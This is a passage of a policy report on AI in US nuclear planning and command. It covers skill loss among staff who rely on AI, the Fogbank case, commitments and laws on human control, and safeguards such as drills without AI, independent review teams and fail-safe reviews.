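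The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to lose their grasp of fractions. The drop more likely reflects missed practice and a reluctance to make an effort once the AI stops providing answers. The experiment can't show whether months of use would make the effect larger or whether people would adjust.

Two smaller studies suggest the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who wrote code without AI accurately recalled a line of it straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had AI. Recalling a line is only a rough sign of understanding it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when help cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. But the people who asked may already have been struggling.

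AI can also improve learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments with results in both directions.

| People tested | Type of AI help | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school mathematics students | A chatbot that could give solutions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Students in the same experiment | A chatbot that gave hints | No detectable difference |
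| 120 people | A chatbot with no restrictions | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people | An assistant they could use as they liked | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 people practising empathic conversation | An AI coach that judged their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 61% of the others, and a gain of 0.98 ahead of about 84%. In the experiment with 211 people, most of the improvement lasted at least a week. The improvement was mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant.

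People who expect to be tested without AI may also use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had qualified for elite contests. The contests may select people who use AI to learn, or the prospect of competing may lead people to use it that way.

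Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across a whole population. The experiments are small, and the companies with data on millions of users don't know what those users can do unaided. For a planning staff, the useful finding is that a recruit who gets finished answers from AI will probably learn less than one who attempts the problem first.

### Fogbank

The United States once lost the knowledge needed to make part of a nuclear weapon, for reasons unrelated to AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration needed more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish the W76 warhead carried by submarine missiles, but found that it no longer knew how to produce it. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

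GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) criticises NNSA for failing to manage difficulties with Fogbank that it had known about in advance. GAO found that NNSA spent $69 million on these difficulties and finished the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late.

Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay. The Arms Control Association blames an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, argues that poor planning and incompetent management did at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. It was partly rebutting politicians who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new weapons and factories.

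Los Alamos described the technical problem in a 2009 article called "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the product was sometimes flawed. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so better records or interviews might not have helped. A machine learning model trained on the old records would probably have missed it too.

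Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by a campaign group, points out that the laboratories recovered the method for making Fogbank once they gave the work some priority. They could test each batch to see whether it was right, but a planning staff that had forgotten how to judge a strike option would have no comparable test.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people can do but can't fully put into words, such as recognising that a result looks wrong. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi called attention to it in their 1995 paper "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". The American weapon designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing, because their computer programs only approximated what happens in an explosion.

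In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if a generation passed without anyone designing weapons, some of the designers' unwritten knowledge could disappear. A country could recover it, but would have to reinvent part of the work because the old documents would not be enough. Some designers also feared that successors who had never seen a nuclear test contradict a computer program would trust the programs too much. This is close to today's worry about AI, though those programs contained ordinary physics.

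A designer who was 30 at the last American nuclear test, in 1992, is now about 64. In 2009 the Los Angeles Times linked the W76 delay to the retirement of Cold War scientists, who took detailed knowledge with them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the evidence did not support the newspaper's conclusions about the state of the nuclear laboratories. The laboratories lose test experience when scientists retire, but younger scientists have learned things from decades of simulations and experiments that their predecessors did not know.

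Official reviews found a wider decline. In 1999 a commission led by Admiral Henry Chiles, a former head of STRATCOM, warned that the weapons laboratories and factories needed to replace an ageing workforce. In 2008 a Defense Science Board task force, also led by Chiles, doubted that the country would keep enough nuclear expertise, including in the military. That year another panel, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, reported a serious decline in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear work. The panel was responding to incidents including a 2007 flight in which a bomber crew unknowingly carried six nuclear missiles across the country.

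Expertise declined in these cases because, after the Cold War, nuclear work lost funding and prestige, tests stopped and experienced people retired. AI was not a cause, so the cases are evidence that nuclear organisations can lose expertise without noticing in time, but not that AI will make them do so.

### Is nuclear planning more exposed than other work?

Nuclear planning has few specialists. If ten people in a country know how to do a particular calculation, two retirements remove a fifth of the expertise. A hospital whose doctors had lost a skill could hire others from elsewhere, but secrecy makes nuclear specialists hard to replace. Universities can't teach the classified parts of the work, and a new employee may wait months for a security clearance.

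Planners also have no real cases to learn from. The Polish researchers could detect a decline because adenomas are common and a laboratory can confirm them, but nobody can count how many nuclear plans worked. If trainers marked planners' answers against the software the planners normally use, a planner who correctly spotted a mistake in it would lose marks.

On the other hand, nuclear organisations hold frequent drills, formally certify people for many jobs and employ some specialists for decades. Drills can maintain a skill if people do the work themselves, but they may cover too few situations. In the flight simulator, pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when instruments were faulty. Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots' training had covered only a few familiar failures.

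Certification gives managers a regular measure of skill if people take the test without AI. Long careers help less than managers might expect, since recent practice mattered more than total experience for the 126 pilots. A civilian planner with 30 years in the job may have spent the last ten approving what the software produced. Military officers usually change posts every few years, so they have less time to acquire a specialist skill.

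Machine learning has probably had little effect so far on the skills of STRATCOM's target planners, because the uses the command has described are mostly in logistics. Image analysts' skills are more likely to be affected first.

### What would a study of nuclear planners measure?

The absence of public studies proves little, since a military command could have tested its own staff in secret. But the subject is also easy to overlook. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they defer to it too much. It doesn't mention testing whether they could still do the work without AI.

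A study would need a different test for each kind of loss:

| Possible loss | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experienced planners get worse | Each planner's score without AI, before its introduction and again a year or more later |
| Recruits never learn | Scores without AI for recruits trained with it and recruits trained without it |
| Reviewers can no longer check the software | The share of deliberately planted errors that they find, and the share of correct results that they reject |
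| The organisation forgets | How long the staff take to produce a sound plan with the software switched off |

Testing only a few planners would make the results hard to interpret. If planners' scores typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, two groups of ten will often differ by four or five points by chance, however many questions each person answers. That is almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Comparing each planner's score with their own earlier score would remove much of this variation. Introducing the software to some teams a year before others would help separate its effect from that of other changes, such as a new training course.

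The researchers would also need questions with known answers. They could use old satellite images of places that inspectors later visited, or damage calculations with a deliberate mistake in the inputs. A judgement such as how an adversary would respond to a strike has no known answer, so they could only ask experts to mark the reasoning without telling them which analysts had used AI.

STRATCOM would have to give planners their first test before they began to rely on AI. If it waited until everyone used AI, it could not tell whether a low score meant that planners had lost a skill or that they had never been very good at the task.

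## Which rules and practices would preserve human judgement?

In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such a study could show whether officers can still do the work without AI. Most official commitments on nuclear AI cover only human control over the decision to launch.

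### What governments have promised

The United States has made the broadest promise. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to analysis, but only if it is "critical", and Su and colleagues found in 2025 that states had not specified which actions they meant. It is therefore unclear whether the promise covers, for example, a satellite detection that puts a bunker on a target list.

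| Commitment | Key words | Does it cover analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, if the analysis is "critical" |
| Joint US, British and French paper, 2022 | The same phrase, applied to "sovereign decisions" | Yes, on the same condition |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not clearly |
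| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| STRATCOM's statement to Congress, 2025 | AI "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" | In general terms, with no specific requirement |

A promise to keep a human in the loop may not protect human judgement much, even if it covers analysis. Lin imagines software that processes all the satellite and radar data and gives the leader a confident recommendation, with nobody else involved. The leader would still be in the loop, but could base a decision only on the software's output. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least prompt people to ask what the person is supposed to do.

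STRATCOM's statements show why the distinction matters. In 2025 the command promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Its March 2026 statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), links AI to "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". The statement doesn't identify the data, but it does refer to analysis, which most of the pledges leave out. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warns that faster operations could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision.

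Russia has no clear official position on whether a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 the commander of its missile forces said that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later.

Attempts to spread the broader American wording have met resistance. The United States put it in the draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted many countries to sign, but according to Shanahan, the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had questioned the wording because they feared that promising human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

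Many of these countries want to discuss a wider set of risks. In papers prepared for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, groups of them raised biased data, design flaws, misuse of AI, and errors that lead to rapid escalation. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command, control and communications.

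### What US law requires

The main American provision is Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act. It states a policy that AI should not compromise how weapons function, how crews confirm that an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These protections cover the weapons and the steps between the president's order and the launch. The section does not specify who or what should prepare the president's options. It also encourages the use of AI in early warning, planning and warhead modelling, as long as the military takes care not to expose its most important systems.

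Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as maintaining "human judgment over critical decisions". The text supports a more modest reading, because officers who turned their keys would satisfy the requirement for human action even if the president had followed a machine's recommendation without question.

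A later law, the defence act for fiscal 2026, does more about analysis, though without mentioning nuclear weapons. The relevant sections are in a part of the act on intelligence, separate from the AI subtitle described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, and section 6603 calls for testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Agencies must also document each system's limitations and where its data came from, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that worked on the bill.

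NGA and DIA are intelligence agencies, so these duties should apply to the software that analyzes satellite images and to the target database. They probably don't apply to STRATCOM's own planning software. An agency could also comply fully without telling a nuclear planner what it had found.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but Liang reports that the committee left that ban out. A separate Senate bill, S.4113, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to "execute" a launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Congress had not finished the defence act when the House produced its text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense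 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* on 8 December 2026.

Legal limits have become more important because the Pentagon is trying to remove the limits AI companies set. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If no law forbids using a language model to rank nuclear targets, a supplier that has accepted those terms can't forbid it either.

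### Disclosing where AI was used

If officials had to disclose their use of generative AI in assessments, as Shanahan proposes, the leader or an adviser could ask how far a conclusion depends on it. Shanahan notes that there may be no time to ask during a crisis, so the assessment would already have to include that information.

A yes-or-no label for the use of generative AI would soon lose its value, because it would apply to so many options that it would barely help readers tell them apart. Suppose that an option draws on 40 assessments and that analysts used generative AI in 5% of all assessments. About 87% of options would then need the label (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If analysts used it in 30%, practically every option would.

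A more useful disclosure would describe what the AI changed. In the earlier example of damage expectancy, a model's new estimate of enemy defences raised the requirement from 200 weapons to 300. The briefing could state that 100 of the 300 weapons depend on that estimate, which a president can question without understanding the model.

There is little direct evidence that disclosure improves decisions, and it could make them worse. The West Point cadets deferred more to an AI they believed was well tested, so a label such as "validated model" might increase deference. A label with the model's error rate on similar cases would instead give the reader a reason to check. The main work in useful disclosure is testing the model on those cases to produce that figure.

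### Recording a human estimate first

An analyst could write down an answer before seeing the AI's. Neither answer would then have influenced the other, and any disagreement would be a reason to look again.

Suppose an analyst and a detector both judge whether each of 1,000 pictures contains a launcher. The analyst is right 80% of the time, the detector 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

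| Result | Pictures, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both right | 760 |
| Detector right, analyst wrong | 190 |
| Analyst right, detector wrong | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

The two disagree on 230 pictures. The team could find 40 of the detector's 50 mistakes by examining those pictures again. It would miss the ten that both got wrong, and most of the pictures it re-examined would be ones the detector had got right.

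At ten minutes a picture, the first estimates alone would take 167 hours for all 1,000 pictures. NGA receives millions of detections a day and could not do this for all of them. But checking a random tenth of the 1,000 pictures this way would take only 17 hours and expose about four mistakes. Over a year, such samples would show how accurate the detector and the analysts are on each kind of picture, provided someone could establish the right answers. The analysts would also get regular practice, which matters if unused skills fade.

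No experiment with nuclear or intelligence staff appears to have tested the practice of recording an answer before seeing the AI's. The cadets and civilians who identified aircraft all answered first, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer. Because nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, it can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that a recorded estimate won't protect a result if the analyst can quietly replace it. The analyst's first answer should stay in the file, and someone else should settle any disagreement with the AI.

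People may also become attached to what they have written and reject good advice. When the detector is much more accurate than the analyst, as in this example, the person settling a disagreement should usually side with the detector unless the second look reveals a specific mistake.

### Practising without the AI

Su and colleagues suggest that governments could take a shutdown mechanism like the one AI companies committed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul and adapt it for nuclear systems. Switching the AI off would be of little use if staff couldn't then do the work without it. One of Lin's criteria for a low-risk use is that people can carry on competently when the AI fails or is unavailable. An exercise with the AI switched off would test this.

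Planners could practise with the learned models turned off. They would keep the older software whose rules they can inspect, because practising without any computers wouldn't be sensible. But they would have to make their own estimates of enemy defences, for example, and justify them to colleagues.

The studies of airline pilots suggest that such exercises should be frequent and varied. A yearly drill in which everyone knows when the software will stop would probably teach less than unannounced drills with a different failure each time.

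To test whether people notice when the AI is wrong, trainers need to leave it on and plant mistakes, because switching it off doesn't test this. An analyst who checks 20 outputs a day might go ten weeks without seeing a real error. If trainers planted a mistake in one of every 200 outputs, the analyst would see one about every two weeks.

Planted errors could cause a false alarm, as NORAD's simulated attack data did in 1979, so trainers should keep them in a copy of the system that can't send anything to commanders or the target database.

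Exercises also take specialists away from their normal work, and staff who work more slowly without AI will fall behind that day. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can fully reproduce nuclear command and control in a real crisis.

### Separate teams working from raw data

A second team could analyse the original images or sensor readings without seeing the first team's AI results. This would offer more protection than having a reviewer read only the finished assessment. Direct sensor data similarly helped officers dismiss the false alarm of June 1980.

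A second team helps more if its mistakes differ from the AI's. Suppose the AI misses 5% of launchers and a separate team misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of launchers. But if half of the launchers the AI misses have camouflage that also fools the team, both will miss about 3%. Giving the team another kind of data, such as radar images or intercepted messages, may then help more than adding analysts.

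Raw data can be false too, as the 1979 alarm showed, so a separate team should also be free to look beyond the data and ask, for example, where a file came from.

The main objection to separate analysis is the shortage of people. If a country has ten specialists, splitting them into two teams of five could leave both teams weaker. The weapons laboratories have kept two design teams that review each other's warheads, but they have months for the reviews. A planning staff might reserve separate analysis for results that would change a war plan substantially, such as a new estimate of enemy defences that affects hundreds of weapons.

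### Fail-safe reviews and the risk framework

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of nuclear systems to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The United States conducted one in 2022. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews that take AI into account, in every country with nuclear weapons.

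Isabelle Williams thinks AI may undermine assumptions on which earlier reviews relied, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. She also points out that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand the models. A review could bring the two groups together.

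The work would be enormous because the estimated 250 systems in US nuclear command, control and communications form 31,125 possible pairs, although most pairs don't exchange data. Shanahan wants studies to include conventional sensors and intelligence networks too. Reviewers could make the work manageable by starting with a few nuclear decisions and tracing the information behind each one back to its source.

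AI also changes too quickly for periodic reviews to keep up. If reviews were held every five years and a supplier updated its model every three months, there would be about 20 updates between reviews. A better rule would require a new check whenever an update could affect warning, planning or advice to the president. Governments would have to keep most of the findings secret, so the public and rival states would have to trust that officials had fixed the problems.

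The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes tests for individual systems, whereas a fail-safe review looks at the whole enterprise. Testers would watch how tired or hurried operators use a model, and measure how often it produces made-up information when given data similar to what it would handle in service. They would also attack the system to see how it and its operators respond. The tests would be stricter for decision support and early warning than for modelling how warheads age.

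Five organisations, including STRATCOM and NNSA, would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. The AI office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear weapons work between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

The observations of tired operators are the most valuable part of the proposal, because they measure the person and the software together. Testers would need roughly 60 wrong outputs to estimate the share of errors that operators catch, to within about ten percentage points. If the system errs 2% of the time, it would take about 3,000 outputs to produce that many, so the testers would have to plant errors.

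The proposal doesn't set a minimum score that a system must reach. It also gives STRATCOM, which wants the software, a large role in judging it. An outside tester with the power to block a system would be a stronger safeguard. The Pentagon's independent testing office could do this work, but Liang reports that the department's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Lin's criteria applied to three tasks

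Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to missile maintenance, searching satellite images and generating options in a crisis. The judgements in the table are not Lin's, although Lin also considers predictive maintenance low-stakes.

| Condition | Missile maintenance | Imagery search | Options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Mostly | Depends on who uses the result | No |
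| Companies already do something similar | Yes, for aircraft and factories | Yes, for ships and oil wells | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | In peacetime | Very little |
| Someone can check it against the truth | For parts that run constantly | Sometimes, by later observation | Not for the enemy's response |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, by replacing parts on a schedule | Partly, since people can't search every picture | Yes, if prepared plans remain available |
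| People can limit the damage from a failure | Usually, with other weapons | Partly, with other sensors | Not after a launch |

AI for maintenance does well on almost every condition. It is weakest for parts that sit unused for years, such as rocket motors, because a wrong prediction might affect a whole class of missiles before anyone noticed. Testing a few motors each year would reduce that risk.

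Imagery search is harder to classify because the same detector can serve different purposes. If it is used only to set the order in which an analyst opens pictures, a false alert wastes a few seconds, but if its detections go straight into a target database, a false alert could become a target. An agency can therefore lower the risk by changing how it uses the output, even if the detector is no more accurate.

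Using AI to generate options in a crisis meets at most one of the conditions. Commanders could still get some of the benefit by letting AI help draft options in peacetime, when planners have time to check them, and relying on people to adapt them in a crisis.

Lin says policymakers can't combine the conditions into a single score, but a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead, since a use might meet five and still be unacceptable because the one way it can fail could start a war. Whether a use meets a condition can also change. A planning tool that staff can do without this year may become essential in ten years if they stop practising working without it.

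### Can states verify limits on AI?

Lin thinks that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can photograph a missile silo under construction, but not software. Inspectors inside a command centre would need to see the code actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise what that code did.

A weak inspection that found nothing would give a government little reassurance. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly using a forbidden system, and inspectors would find such a system only 10% of the time. If they found nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 47%.

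Su and colleagues accept that blanket bans on military AI are unlikely, but think rules about behaviour are more promising. They point to Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 that set procedures for dangerous encounters between their forces. Each side could see whether the other's ships kept their distance. A modern agreement might set rules for underwater drones that approach missile submarines, whatever software the drones use.

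This approach works less well for analysis, which produces nothing a rival can observe. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI that processed sonar data to track Chinese submarines. China could object to a ship or drone that followed its submarines, but it could not confirm that analysts had stopped running the software.

Some promises are useful without verification because a government benefits from keeping them even if its rival cheats. A country lowers its own risk of accidental war by keeping a person in charge of its launch decision, recording human estimates or practising without AI. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards through cooperative security agreements. Governments could begin by describing their safeguards to one another, although a description is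 weaker evidence than an inspection.

Verification matters much more when a country that holds back would be worse off if its rival cheated. Lin concludes that governments shouldn't rely on mutual agreements to give up useful AI, and should focus on limiting their own risky uses. Competitive pressure may make even that difficult, since generals will want to know what they are giving up.

### Would restraint cost warning time or accuracy?

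Some rules would do more harm than others. Forbidding AI to search satellite images could do a great deal of harm. If a detector made 200 mistakes in 10,000 images and analysts without it made 2,000, a ban would add 1,800 mistakes, and the analysts would also get through far fewer images. Asking them to judge a small random sample before consulting the detector would do much less harm.

In Blair's timetable for a missile warning, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, so a two-minute check that had to finish first would take more than a quarter of that time. A separate team could instead examine the satellite and radar data while officers gathered the president's advisers. This would require people and equipment but might not reduce the president's time to deliberate.

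Williams warns of the opposite problem, that AI could speed up decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up.

How much a country gives up through restraint also depends on its weapons. A state with no silo missiles to launch on warning can make a slower and more careful assessment, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos.

### Should the law ban some uses?

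A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would have wide support and few drawbacks. Lin says nobody has seriously proposed such a system, which makes the ban easy to accept but limits what it would achieve. It would still bind future officials who might want such a system, and would replace a policy that a president can revise with a law that only Congress can change. Critics quoted by Su and colleagues warn that promises of human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

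Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting would cover the analysis, but it would be harder to draft. If "AI" included fixed-rule software, the ban could cover programs that STRATCOM has used for years. If it included only learned models, lawmakers would have to decide whether the ban applied to a detector that finds a bunker, a program that predicts bad weather on a bomber's route, or a language model that summarises a report about the target. A strict ban might lead planners to discard accurate information, while a loose one might let them use almost any AI tool as long as a person typed the final target list.

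A broad ban on AI in nuclear work could also prevent uses that strengthen human control. Lin suggests that AI could flag signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons had become unreliable, so that a person could investigate, or could help guards confirm a visitor's identity from the visitor's walk.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by banning specific steps instead of a technology. For example, they could forbid a machine-generated target from entering a war plan until a named analyst had examined the original evidence, or forbid software from ranking nuclear options for the president during a crisis. A government's inspectors could check its own records, though not a rival's. But unless the law also required enough staff or limited the number of targets, an analyst might have only seconds to examine the evidence for each one.
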